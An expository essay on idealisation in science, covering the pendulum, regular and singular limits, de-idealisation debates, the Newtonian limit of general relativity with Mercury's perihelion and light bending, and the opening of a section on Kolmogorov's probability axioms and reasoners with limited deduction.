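# Idealisation in theoretical work: when results survive more realistic assumptions

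## What idealisation is and how it can be checked

In science and philosophy, idealisation is the deliberate use of a false assumption to make a problem simpler. Physicists leave out friction, economists assume that buyers never make mistakes, and biologists who model foxes and hares treat all foxes as identical. Theorists still rely on the conclusions they draw from such assumptions, and a good part of the philosophy of science concerns when they are right to do so.

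Galileo's pendulum is an old and simple case of idealisation. Galileo held that a pendulum of a given length takes the same time over every swing, however wide. In modern notation, the period, or time for one full swing, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not include the width of the swing. Real pendulums depart from this law. Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, and each swing is a little smaller than the one before. *Idealisation and Galileo’s Pendulum Discoveries* argues that the evidence of the time was against Galileo, and that his laws could win acceptance only once people stopped judging scientific claims by how the world immediately appears to behave.

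The force that pulls the bob back along its arc is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians. The derivation introduces the falsehood by replacing sin θ with θ. At 20 degrees this overstates the force by about 2%. The effect on the period is smaller, because the bob spends most of its time at narrower angles. *Simple Pendulum Revisited* gives the first correction, which is to multiply the ideal period by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is now the widest angle of the swing. This adds about 0.2% at 10 degrees and 0.8% at 20.

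*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2015) describes a laboratory course in which most students arrived believing, from earlier physics classes, that a pendulum's period does not depend on the angle of its swing. They timed a pendulum at 10 and at 20 degrees, and precise timing showed that this is only approximately true. For a pendulum a metre long, fifty swings take a little over half a second longer at 20 degrees than at 10.

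The philosopher of physics John Norton distinguishes approximation from idealisation in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). In his terms, an approximation is an inexact description of the real system that involves no other system, such as writing θ for sin θ in the equation of a real pendulum. An idealisation introduces a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the first. For the pendulum, this could be a weight sliding without friction along a cycloid, the curve that a point on the rim of a rolling wheel traces. Christiaan Huygens proved in 1659 that such a weight takes the same time to reach the bottom wherever it starts, so Galileo's law is exactly true of it. Most writers also use "idealisation" for the false assumption itself. De-idealisation means replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and seeing what happens to the result.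 Adding the θ²/16 term does this on a small scale.

Norton's own example is a body falling through a thin medium. Its speed after time t is gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 and so on, where k measures the friction. Early in the fall, when k is small, gt alone is a good approximation of the speed. Imagining a body that falls in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, promotes the approximation to an idealisation. This promotion sometimes fails. A colony of bacteria grows roughly exponentially, and the exponential law fits larger colonies better because fractions of a bacterium matter less. But a colony of infinitely many bacteria does not grow exponentially, because the law then reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

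### Regular and singular limits

Many idealisations push some quantity to an extreme, such as zero friction or infinitely many molecules. Norton uses three solids to show that a system near the extreme need not have properties near those of the extreme system.

Placing a cylinder of radius 1 and length a between two hemispheres of the same radius makes a capsule with surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the capsule approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio of surface to volume is 2. The capsule's ratio also approaches 2, and is already 2.013 at a = 100. We can therefore safely reason about the infinite cylinder in place of a very long capsule.

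If the sphere is instead stretched in one direction, it becomes an ellipsoid of half-length a, which also seems to approach an infinite cylinder of radius 1. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so its surface-to-volume ratio tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. The cylinder's ratio is 2. The ratios remain different however far the ellipsoid is stretched, because it tapers. A thin slice of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of about 2/r, and halfway from the centre to the tip the radius is always 0.87. Stretching moves the tapered parts further from the centre, but they still count towards the total. The cylinder remains a good approximation for questions about the region near the middle.

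As a sphere of radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to zero. But no infinitely large sphere exists that could have a ratio of zero, because a sphere consists of points at the same distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far from another.

Norton distinguishes the limit of a property (the number that the property approaches) from the property of a limit system (the number for the imagined system at the extreme). The limit of the property is a sound approximation in all three cases. The limit system is a sound idealisation only where the two numbers agree.

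Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, follow the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield in calling a limit regular when both numbers exist and agree, and singular when both exist and differ. By this definition, the capsule's ratio has a regular limit and the ellipsoid's a singular one, while the growing sphere fits neither category. The distinction matters in practice because a small departure from the ideal is guaranteed to make only a small difference in a regular limit, but not in a singular one. More precisely, in a regular limit, for any tolerance ε there is a margin δ such that every system within δ of the ideal one gives a result within ε of the ideal result.

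Their example of the failure is a staircase one metre high and one metre deep. A carpet that follows the steps has to be two metres long, whether there are four steps or four thousand. An imaginary staircase with infinitely many steps is a straight ramp √2 (about 1.41) metres long. Someone who treats four thousand steps as infinitely many would therefore buy a carpet almost 60 centimetres too short.

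Infinite systems in physics can behave even more strangely. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs, a crude model of a crystal. Every finite row conserves energy, and its present state determines its future, but an infinite row can start to move with no cause and no source of energy. Physicists who work with infinite systems of this kind rule out this behaviour by adding conditions, such as a bound on how far any mass may move. Norton points out that they use the behaviour of finite systems to decide which conditions to add.

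Whether physics can do without infinite idealisations is disputed. Boiling is the standard example. In statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from that of molecules, the equations give a perfectly abrupt change of phase only for a system of infinitely many molecules, but real water has finitely many. In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues describe two camps. Robert Batterman and others hold that the explanation needs the infinite system, and that boiling is therefore in some sense emergent, while Butterfield, Norton and others hold that the explanation can do without it.

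Norton illustrates his side with the curve (x/L)²ⁿ, which is smooth for every finite n. As n grows, the curve flattens towards zero between −L and L and becomes steeper outside, so the limiting curve has a sudden jump. The jump describes the curve for a large finite n extremely well, and nobody needs an object for which n is infinite. He adds that if real substances did show true jumps, the atomic theory of matter would be refuted. Nguyen and Frigg trace part of the disagreement to a choice of property. The limit is singular if the property is the abruptness itself, which no finite system has. It is regular if the property is the whole curve of free energy (the quantity from which the other thermal properties follow), because the finite curves converge on the infinite one point by point. They do not say which choice is right, though the free energy curve seems to be enough for someone who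 only wants to predict what a kettle will do.

Whether an idealisation is safe depends on which property we care about. In Norton's example, a clay brick is a good model of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but useless for studying whether they float.

### Why scientists idealise

Some idealisations are meant to be temporary. In a 1985 paper, the philosopher and historian Ernan McMullin called these Galilean. The scientist simplifies to make calculation possible, then adds the complications back later. McMullin also distinguished simplifying the theory from simplifying the experiment. The lecture chapter *Idealisation* gives an example of each: treating the Earth as a sphere, and pumping the air out of a room before dropping a feather. Pumping leaves some air behind. A NASA test chamber still held about two grams afterwards, enough to ruffle the feather slightly.

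McMullin took the later additions as evidence that a model describes something real. If it does, correcting its false assumptions should improve its predictions, and it would be odd for a completely wrong model to keep improving this way. His main case was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles a motionless nucleus and obeys Newton's mechanics. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld replaced the Newtonian motion with relativistic motion. The revised model predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, small splittings in its lines that Bohr's model had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's model for electrons moving much slower than light.

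Some idealisations are not meant to be removed. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg describes two kinds besides Galilean idealisation. A minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make the essential difference to a phenomenon. The usual example is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that can point only up or down. Such a model is justified because it helps explain the phenomenon by showing which factors matter, so more computing power would be no reason to add the others back. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same thing, as weather forecasters do, because accuracy, generality and simplicity trade off against one another and no single model can serve every purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, restate the three-way division and conclude that idealisation is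 not a unified concept.

Walmsley criticises this division in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objecting that Weisberg's minimalist kind is too minimal and that his account of multiple models misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important current use of several models at once. Even if the kinds need to be redefined, people idealise for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different check. Someone who left out friction to save labour should be able to say roughly how much it matters, while someone who left it out as irrelevant has made a claim about the world that could be false.

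### Three ways to check

The most informative check is to derive an error term, a formula for how far the ideal result can be from the true one. The pendulum has such a formula. Nguyen and Frigg work out another for a ski-jumper, whom they model as a block sliding down a frictionless slope. With simple friction added, the real skier trails the ideal one after time t by ½gμt² cos θ, where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is now the angle of the slope. On a 35-degree slope with μ = 0.05, the gap after two seconds is about 80 centimetres, out of roughly eleven metres travelled. The model can still be informative when friction is not negligible, because more friction only widens the interval in which the real skier must be.

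An error term also lets people with different needs decide how large a swing they can treat as ideal. *Simple Pendulum Revisited* notes that a student who measures g with a pendulum will be less than 10% out for any swing under 45 degrees, an error that rough equipment might hide. The pendulums of antique astronomical clocks swing less than 1.5 degrees, according to *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*. At 1.5 degrees the correction is only about four parts in 100,000, but that adds up to nearly four seconds a day. The first correction also doesn't account for the whole error. At 90 degrees the true period is about 1.18 times the ideal one, while adding the θ²/16 term gives only 1.15.

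Outside textbook problems, scientists rarely have a full error term. Real skiers meet uneven snow, air resistance that depends on their posture, and perhaps forces nobody has thought of. Nguyen and Frigg concede that scientists then estimate the size of the error from background knowledge, and that in doing so they assume, but cannot prove, that the limit would be regular if someone knew every factor and let each one go to its ideal value. Sometimes the assumption is wrong. Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies attract one another by gravity, paths that start arbitrarily close together can still diverge, so close agreement at the start allows accurate prediction only for a limited time.

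Where nobody can bound the error in general, it may still be possible to relax one assumption and recompute. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas on the assumption that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Johannes van der Waals put both back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a measures the attraction between the molecules, and b measures the space they occupy. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. The two extra terms are tiny in a thin, warm gas (around 0.2% each for nitrogen at room conditions) but not in a cold, dense one. Van der Waals's equation therefore shows where the ideal law can be trusted. It also predicts, at least qualitatively, that gases condense into liquids, which the ideal law does not. But it makes false assumptions too, such as that molecules are hard, featureless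 balls, so the reliability of the check depends on how accurate van der Waals's equation is.

A third method compares models that make different false assumptions, and it needs no formula connecting them. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several such models reach the same conclusion, that conclusion probably does not depend on any one of the false assumptions. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among false models is no evidence of truth unless there is reason to think at least one of them is accurate enough. They added that models often agree because they share an assumption nobody has varied.

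Weisberg answered Orzack and Sober with a new account of the method, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. The analyst looks for a causal structure that all the models share and that produces the result in each. This leads to a conditional claim that if the structure is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. For example, in a wide range of predator-prey models, a poison that kills both species leaves prey more common relative to predators than before. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether a particular orchard has the structure. Weisberg's answer seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Orzack and Sober, because robustness on its own supports only the conditional claim.

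### Whether idealisations need checking at all

McMullin's account required that idealisations be replaceable, at least in principle. Several philosophers have since denied that this is possible, or that it matters. Collin Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that the false assumptions of many models are so entangled that they can't be corrected separately. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan say that the idea of reversing an idealisation gets the history backwards, since scientists usually begin with a simple model and never had a full description to go back to. Angela Potochnik holds that idealisations are rampant and unchecked, and that scientists often don't aim to reduce them.

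Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that the critics have attacked an idealised version of de-idealisation, in which a model is justified only once someone has traced it back to a complete description of the world. Nobody has a complete description of anything, and by that standard physicists in the 1920s had no justification for using Bohr's model, because they knew nothing about the inside of the proton. Luo and Chua require only that we show the model is close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something there is reason to think more realistic.

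They find that physicists do this in several ways. The strictest is to vary a parameter within one family of models, as with the van der Waals equation, but this is often impossible. For example, setting the cosmological constant (a term for the energy of empty space) to zero ought to turn a curved model universe into a flat one, but discontinuities in the energy prevent convergence.

Physicists can then look for the same feature in a different family of models. The early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularity at the centre, where general relativity breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise without perfect symmetry, given some general conditions and a region, called a trapped surface, from which light cannot spread outwards. Their proof left open whether trapped surfaces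 ever form, and Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that they can, from generic starting conditions. This is a strong example of robustness analysis because the later models dropped the assumption under suspicion. All of the models still assume general relativity, so their agreement is no evidence about what happens where that theory fails.

Luo and Chua's most permissive form compares the model with measurements over time. They give little weight to a single good prediction and look instead at whether the gap between prediction and measurement shrinks as scientists refine the model. Bohr's model passed for a while, matching a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures and improving with Sommerfeld's changes. Then discrepancies appeared that no refinement could remove, and physicists were losing faith in the model before Schrödinger's theory replaced it.

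Physicists dismissed the Ising model for decades as a mathematical curiosity. Measurements in the 1960s of fluids near their critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, changed their minds. One of the numbers compared was an exponent relating pressure to volume. Experiments put it near 4.2, while older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model predicted 5.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer, with an error of 1.0 rather than 1.2. Luo and Chua base their case on the closer agreement that came later, as both calculations and experiments improved.

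A stricter reader might object that comparing a model with measurements is ordinary testing and needs no new name. Luo and Chua are willing to drop the name as long as the practice counts as a justification. They also argue that the size and pattern of a model's errors show where it is safe to use, which a record of successes alone does not. Their examples cannot settle how far this applies outside physics, because physics has plentiful measurements and often gains a more realistic theory eventually.

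Potochnik is probably right that scientists leave many idealisations unchecked, but that doesn't make the conclusions safe. The carpet buyer, for example, had no warning that his limit was singular. We can ask of any theory based on a false assumption which of its claims survive a more realistic one, how accurately they hold, and how anyone knows. These questions apply both to Newton's gravity, which is a limit of Einstein's, and to an account of a reasoner with unlimited computation.

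## Newtonian gravity and general relativity

In the theory of gravity that Isaac Newton published in 1687, every body pulls on every other with a force that acts instantly across empty space and weakens with the square of the distance. Albert Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, has no such force. Matter curves spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. Astronomers and engineers still use Newton's equations for most work. Physicists can derive those equations from Einstein's with a few extra assumptions, and they can use this derivation, called the Newtonian limit, to estimate roughly how wrong Newton's equations are in a given case.

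### Deriving the limit

Newton's theory is easiest to compare with Einstein's if we write it in terms of the gravitational potential Φ. Outside a round body of mass M, at a distance r from its centre, Φ = −GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant. The theory then consists of a law of motion and a law for the potential:

acceleration = −(slope of Φ)

∇²Φ = 4πGρ

The potential Φ obeys Poisson's equation, in which ρ is the density of matter and ∇²Φ is the sum of the rates at which the slope of Φ changes in each of the three directions of space.

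The basic quantity in general relativity is the metric, a rule for working out how much time a clock records on a journey. Far from any matter, a clock that moves a short distance (dx, dy, dz) during a short time dt records a time dτ, where

dτ² = dt² − (dx² + dy² + dz²)/c²

and c is the speed of light. A moving clock therefore records slightly less time than one at rest. Near matter, the coefficients of dt², dx² and so on vary from place to place.

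To reach Newton's theory, we assume that gravity is weak, so the metric coefficients barely differ from their values in flat spacetime and we can ignore products of these differences. We also assume that bodies move slowly, so (v/c)² is tiny, and that the source of gravity is static. Let the coefficient of dt² be 1 + h, where h is small and varies with place but not with time.

A freely falling body follows a geodesic, the nearest thing to a straight line in curved spacetime. The philosopher of physics Samuel Fletcher (2022), in *Foundations of General Relativity*, describes this principle as the relativistic counterpart of Newton's first law. Over short stretches, a geodesic is also the path on which the body's own clock records the most time. Since √(1 + x) is about 1 + x/2 for small x, the clock of a slow body records

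dτ ≈ dt (1 + h/2 − v²/2c²)

The coefficients of dx², dy² and dz² also change, but (v/c)² multiplies those changes, so we can drop them. The clock records the most time when the total of v²/2 − c²h/2 over the journey is smallest.

School algebra is enough to see what this requires of a falling stone. Suppose that c²h/2 rises steadily with height y, so that c²h/2 = gy for some constant g. The stone is at height y₁ at the start and y₂ at the end of a journey that lasts 2s seconds, and we want its height y at the halfway point. Its upward speed is (y − y₁)/s in the first half and (y₂ − y)/s in the second. The part of the total that depends on y is

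(y − y₁)²/2s + (y₂ − y)²/2s − gys

This is a quadratic in y, and its lowest point is where

(y₂ − y)/s − (y − y₁)/s = −gs

The upward speed falls by gs in s seconds, so the stone accelerates downwards at g. The same argument in every direction shows that, in general, acceleration is minus the slope of c²h/2. The geodesic equation, which describes free fall in any spacetime, reduces to this result under our three assumptions. The result matches Newton's law of motion if h = 2Φ/c², which makes the coefficient of dt² equal to 1 + 2Φ/c².

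So far Φ is only a new name for c²h/2. We still have to show that it depends on matter in the way Newton's potential does. Fletcher gives one form of Einstein's equation as

R_ab = (8πG/c⁴)(T_ab − ½T g_ab) − Λg_ab

Here R_ab measures curvature, T_ab describes energy and momentum, T is a single number computed from T_ab, and g_ab is the metric. The cosmological constant Λ is far too small to matter in the solar system. Each of a and b stands for time or one of the directions of space, so this is a set of ten equations. In slow, static matter almost all the energy is the energy of mass, ρc², so both T and the time-time part of T_ab equal ρc². The right-hand side of the time-time equation is then (8πG/c⁴)(ρc² − ½ρc²), or 4πGρ/c². The left-hand side reduces to ∇²Φ/c² once we drop products of small quantities and terms that involve change over time. Cancelling c² leaves Poisson's equation.

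### How small the corrections are

The derivation neglects two quantities, GM/(rc²) and (v/c)². They are equal in a circular orbit, because Newton's theory gives v² = GM/r there, and similar in size in most other closed orbits. The Earth circles the Sun at 30 kilometres a second, so both are about one part in 100 million.

GM/(rc²) also determines how much gravity slows a clock. According to *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory* (2026), a review from the Particle Data Group, the rates of two clocks at rest differ by the difference in potential divided by c², plus much smaller terms. The table compares a clock at rest in each place with one far away.

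| Place | GM/(rc²) | Time the clock loses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 60 microseconds |
| Sun's surface | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 seconds |
| Surface of a neutron star (1.4 solar masses, radius 12 km) | 0.17 | 4.6 hours |
| Just outside a black hole's horizon | almost 0.5 | almost the whole day |

The simple formula would give 4.1 hours for the neutron star, so the terms it leaves out already matter there.

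The error in Newtonian gravity outside a round, motionless body can be calculated exactly, like the pendulum's. To hover at a distance r, a rocket needs an acceleration of GM/r² divided by √(1 − 2GM/(rc²)). Near the Earth, the correction to Newton's value is less than one part in a billion. At the surface of the neutron star it is about 23%, and it grows without limit as the rocket approaches a black hole's horizon.

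### Mercury's orbit and the bending of light

An error that is negligible over one orbit can add up over hundreds. If the Sun's inverse-square pull were the only influence on a planet, the planet would retrace the same ellipse for ever. In general relativity the pull is very slightly stronger than inverse-square close to the Sun, so the ellipse slowly turns, and the planet's closest point to the Sun (its perihelion) moves forward. The angle per orbit, in radians, is

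6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how far it departs from a circle.

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury has a = 57.9 million kilometres and e = 0.206, so the angle is 27.8 kilometres divided by 55.5 million kilometres, or 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. That is about 0.1035 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

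Mercury's perihelion moves by about 575 arcseconds a century, and Newton's theory accounts for about 532 of them. Venus contributes about 278 of those, Jupiter 154 and the Earth 90, with small amounts from the other planets. So even in the most famous failure of Newtonian gravity, the Newtonian calculation gives more than nine tenths of the answer. The relativistic part can be far larger where gravity is stronger. The orbit of the first known pair of neutron stars turns by more than four degrees a year.

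Newtonian gravity fails in a different way for the bending of starlight. If we treat light as a stream of Newtonian particles moving at speed c, the Sun should deflect a ray by 2GM/(c²b), where b is the ray's closest distance to the Sun's centre. A ray that grazes the Sun should bend by about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity gives exactly twice as much, about 1.75 arcseconds.

The missing half comes from the terms we dropped. *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation* (2019), also by Fletcher, gives the full weak-field metric, in which the coefficients of dx², dy² and dz² change by as much as the coefficient of dt². This barely affects a planet's motion, because the change is multiplied by (v/c)², which is tiny for a planet. For light, (v/c)² is 1, so the curvature of space bends the ray as much as the slowing of clocks does. The deflections predicted by the two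 theories both approach zero as gravity weakens, but the Newtonian figure stays 50% too small. Weak gravity alone is therefore not enough to make Newton's theory accurate.

Einstein had expected space to stay flat at this level of approximation. In November 1915 his new equations gave curved space instead, and *Einstein's Intuition* (2006) describes his amazement, which he reported in letters to his friend Michele Besso. Four years later the astronomer Arthur Eddington organised two expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Their main results for the deflection of starlight were about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, both much closer to Einstein's figure than to Newton's.

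### Whether the picture survives or only the numbers

Newtonian calculations of planetary orbits and ocean tides still hold under general relativity, with corrections that few users need. The same is true of the inverse-square law, which laboratory experiments have also confirmed at separations of about a tenth of a millimetre.

Parts of Newton's broader account of gravity and time fail in general relativity. Changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, not instantly, and clocks don't share a single absolute time. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and positions would drift by kilometres a day if engineers ignored this. Newton's theory also has no horizons or gravitational waves. It allows two stars to orbit each other for ever, but pairs of neutron stars spiral slowly inwards as gravitational waves carry off their energy.

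Some of these failures involve a singular limit. If we treat 1/c² as a number that can shrink to zero, the pull at a fixed distance from a star approaches Newton's value smoothly. But there is a maximum speed for every value of 1/c² above zero, and it disappears abruptly at zero. Buchert and Mädler (2019), in their editorial note to an English translation of a paper by the physicist Jürgen Ehlers, report that black holes turn into point masses in the limit. The radius of the horizon, 2GM/c², shrinks to zero, so the limit can't be used to study horizons.

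However, part of Einstein's picture carries over to Newton's theory. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote Newtonian gravity as a theory of curved spacetime. In this version, called Newton-Cartan theory, falling bodies follow geodesics and gravity is not a force, but all clocks still agree and space at any moment is flat. The curvature shows up as tidal effects. For example, two stones falling side by side towards the Earth's centre drift together, although no force pushes them together. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) gives the theory's central equation as R_ab = 4πρt_a t_b, where t_a represents absolute time and the units make G equal to 1. This is Poisson's equation in geometric form.

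In a 1981 paper, now available in English as Ehlers (2019), Ehlers set out a "frame theory" that contains both Newtonian gravity and general relativity. It has a parameter λ, equal to 1/c². As *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit* (2009) explains, the frame theory reduces to general relativity if λ is positive and to Newton-Cartan theory if λ is zero. The events that a flash of light can reach form a cone in spacetime. As λ approaches zero, these cones open out into flat surfaces, each a single moment of absolute time.

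Ehlers wanted to know when whole solutions converge, which requires more than a resemblance between two sets of equations. David Malament proved in 1986 that if the measurements of time and space in a family of relativistic spacetimes converge smoothly enough, so does the standard of free fall. If the description of matter also converges, the limit obeys the geometric form of Poisson's equation. This limiting theory is slightly more general than Newton's because it allows a background rotation that varies from place to place. It reduces to Newton's theory if the rotation depends only on time, as it does for an isolated system in otherwise empty space.

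Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that Einstein's theory replaced Newton's and did not contain it as a special case, because words such as "mass" and "space" had changed their meaning. Ehlers replied that the frame theory lets us compare the meanings as well as the formulas. For example, both theories use the same kind of mathematical object to specify which motions count as free fall, and this explains why inertial mass equals gravitational mass in each. But Buchert recalls that Ehlers later became more cautious and said that one should work with either general relativity or Newton's laws. The equations for a uniform expanding cloud of dust are identical in the two theories, but they describe expanding space in general relativity and a cloud spreading through fixed space in Newton's theory.

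Others doubted that the limit could explain why Newton's theory works. The speed of light doesn't vary, and Fritz Rohrlich objected in 1989 that a sequence of imaginary worlds with faster and faster light tells us nothing about the accuracy of Newton's formulas in this one. *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation* answers him by rescaling the units of length along with λ, so that the speed of light is the same throughout. A smaller λ then represents slower bodies, or a greater distance from the same mass. This seems to me the right reply to put on Fletcher's behalf

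, since it turns the limit into a claim about actual planets and stars.

Whether a family of spacetimes has a Newtonian limit also depends on which measurements we require to converge. Ehlers mostly checked convergence point by point. But one can construct a family in which gravity's effect on clocks vanishes at every point as λ shrinks, while a spike in that effect grows taller and narrower near one moment. The reading of a clock that runs through the spike does not converge to the Newtonian one. *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation* therefore recommends a stricter standard that also covers measurements over finite stretches of space and time. The usual standards that compare two infinite spacetimes everywhere at once are too strict, because under them no relativistic family has a Newtonian limit.

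It is also unclear how much of Newton's theory the limit covers. Buchert and Mädler state that some Newtonian solutions have no relativistic counterpart, whereas Fletcher treats the question as open and conjectures that every Newtonian spacetime is a suitable limit. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* claims only that suitable sequences of relativistic models converge to Newtonian ones, and shows that even this fails in a universe with one dimension of space and one of time. In our four dimensions, the limit preserves more than numerical predictions, but the picture of gravity it preserves is free fall through curved spacetime, which Newton never proposed, rather than his force at a distance.

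### Neptune, Vulcan and the use of small errors

For more than two centuries, nobody had a better theory from which to derive Newton's and so explain its accuracy. Astronomers had to judge it by its residuals, the differences between calculated and observed positions that remained after they had accounted for every known influence.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier had relied on a faulty rule for the spacing of planets and placed Neptune about a fifth too far from the Sun, but the direction he gave was still nearly right.

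Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury. In 1859 he reported that its perihelion moved 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain, a figure that Simon Newcomb later raised to 43. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which came to be called Vulcan, or a group of smaller bodies close to the Sun. Several observers claimed to have seen Vulcan, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. This fitted Mercury's motion, but better calculations of the Moon's orbit soon ruled it out.

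The philosopher George Smith writes in *Closing the Loop* that by 1887 no scientific theory had been tested more extensively or more stringently than Newton's, yet three decades later physicists were replacing it. In his account, those tests relied mainly on residuals, the discrepancies between calculated and observed motions. Astronomers calculate how the planets would move if the theory were true and their list of influences complete. They look for a physical source of any discrepancy, add it to the calculation, and then look for the smaller discrepancies that the larger one had hidden. A source that a telescope can confirm independently, such as Neptune, is much better evidence for the theory than a number adjusted to fit.

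An astronomer who calculates the orbit of Uranus assuming there are seven planets uses the calculation to find out whether anything is missing. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, follows Smith in calling this Newtonian idealisation. In Galilean idealisation, such as leaving out air resistance, the theorist usually knows what is missing. The astronomer's calculation must be very precise, because an arithmetic error could be mistaken for the effect of a new planet.

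Newton also took some care that his reasoning would tolerate small errors. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of Kepler's area rule, by which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton showed that if the rule holds very nearly, the force on the planet points very nearly at the Sun. He needed this result to infer the force safely from imperfect observations.

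Smith warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere. He thinks it succeeded because the law of gravity is simple and the difficulty lay in the complicated motions, which turned out to be mostly gravitational, but in optics light itself is complicated. Fleig-Goldstein nonetheless argues that psychologists can use the method by calculating how an ideally rational person would behave and treating departures from this as evidence of limited memory or computation. Whether human thought is simple enough for this is an empirical question that the success of celestial mechanics can't answer.

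Mercury also shows that scientists may need a theory to find the evidence against it. Astronomers could find the 43 arcseconds only by subtracting the 532 that Newton's theory attributes to the other planets. If that theory had been badly wrong about the pull of Venus, the remainder would not have been a real effect, and Einstein's success in explaining it would have been a coincidence. Einstein could use the figure because his theory gives almost exactly the same planetary pulls.

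Newton, however, was not simplifying a better theory that he already knew. He idealised when he treated planets as points or left out their smaller pulls, and he could often estimate the resulting error. He could not estimate the error from assuming absolute time or instant gravity, because he had no theory without them. Those assumptions became idealisations only in retrospect, once physicists could use Einstein's theory to calculate the error. This limits what the case can show about other theories, including the models of agents that the AI researcher Richard Ngo has compared with Newtonian physics. The derivation explains why Newton's theory works, but for two centuries the reason to trust it was how well it had matched precise observations.

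Cosmologists have to idealise general relativity itself to apply it to the whole universe. Their standard models spread matter perfectly evenly through space, although real matter forms stars and galaxies. The philosopher Roberto Torretti complained in 2000 that cosmologists seemed unable or unwilling to de-idealise these models. Weatherall replies that they do so in part, by adding small variations in density and keeping only the largest resulting terms. This works well for the early universe, because the faint microwave radiation left over from that time is almost the same in every direction. Cosmologists used such calculations to rule out fast-moving "hot" dark matter and, from 2003, to measure how much ordinary and dark matter the universe contains. In 1998, two groups also used the uniform model as a baseline when they compared the speeds of objects at different distances and found that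 the expansion of the universe is accelerating. But as density variations grow, keeping only the largest terms stops being accurate. Einstein and Ernst Straus tried in 1945 to fit individual stars into an expanding universe, and others have since built "Swiss cheese" models of universes with holes in them. Weatherall agrees with Torretti that seeking an exact solution containing even the galaxies is hopeless.

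## Kolmogorov's axioms and reasoners with limited powers of deduction

In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for probability that mathematicians still use, in a short German book called *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. He had in mind chance events such as the fall of a die, but many philosophers and economists also read the axioms as rules for how strongly a rational person should believe things. On this reading they describe someone who has an exact degree of belief in everything and overlooks no logical consequence. Nobody is like this, so we need to know which parts of the theory still apply to people and machines with limited powers of deduction.

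### The axioms and what came before them

The theory starts with a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. An event is a collection of outcomes, and P(A) stands for the probability of the event A. Textbooks now usually give three axioms:

1. No probability is negative.
2. The probability that one of the outcomes occurs is 1.
3. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

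The list of events in the third axiom may be infinite, and mathematicians call this strong form countable additivity. Kolmogorov first required additivity only for two events at a time, then used a separate axiom to extend it to infinite lists. He admitted that the extra axiom's empirical meaning was hard to explain, because any random process we observe gives only finitely many events. He regarded infinite collections of events as idealised models and adopted the axiom because it had proved useful.

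By then probability was an old and successful subject. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game by counting equally likely cases. Edmond Halley priced annuities from mortality records in 1693. Jacob Bernoulli proved, in work published in 1713, that an event's frequency over many independent trials is probably close to its probability. Some of the modern, infinite parts of the subject also came before the axioms. Émile Borel showed in 1909 that each decimal digit appears equally often in almost every number between 0 and 1, and Norbert Wiener built a probability model of Brownian motion in 1923. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describe Kolmogorov's book as a synthesis of earlier scholars' ideas.

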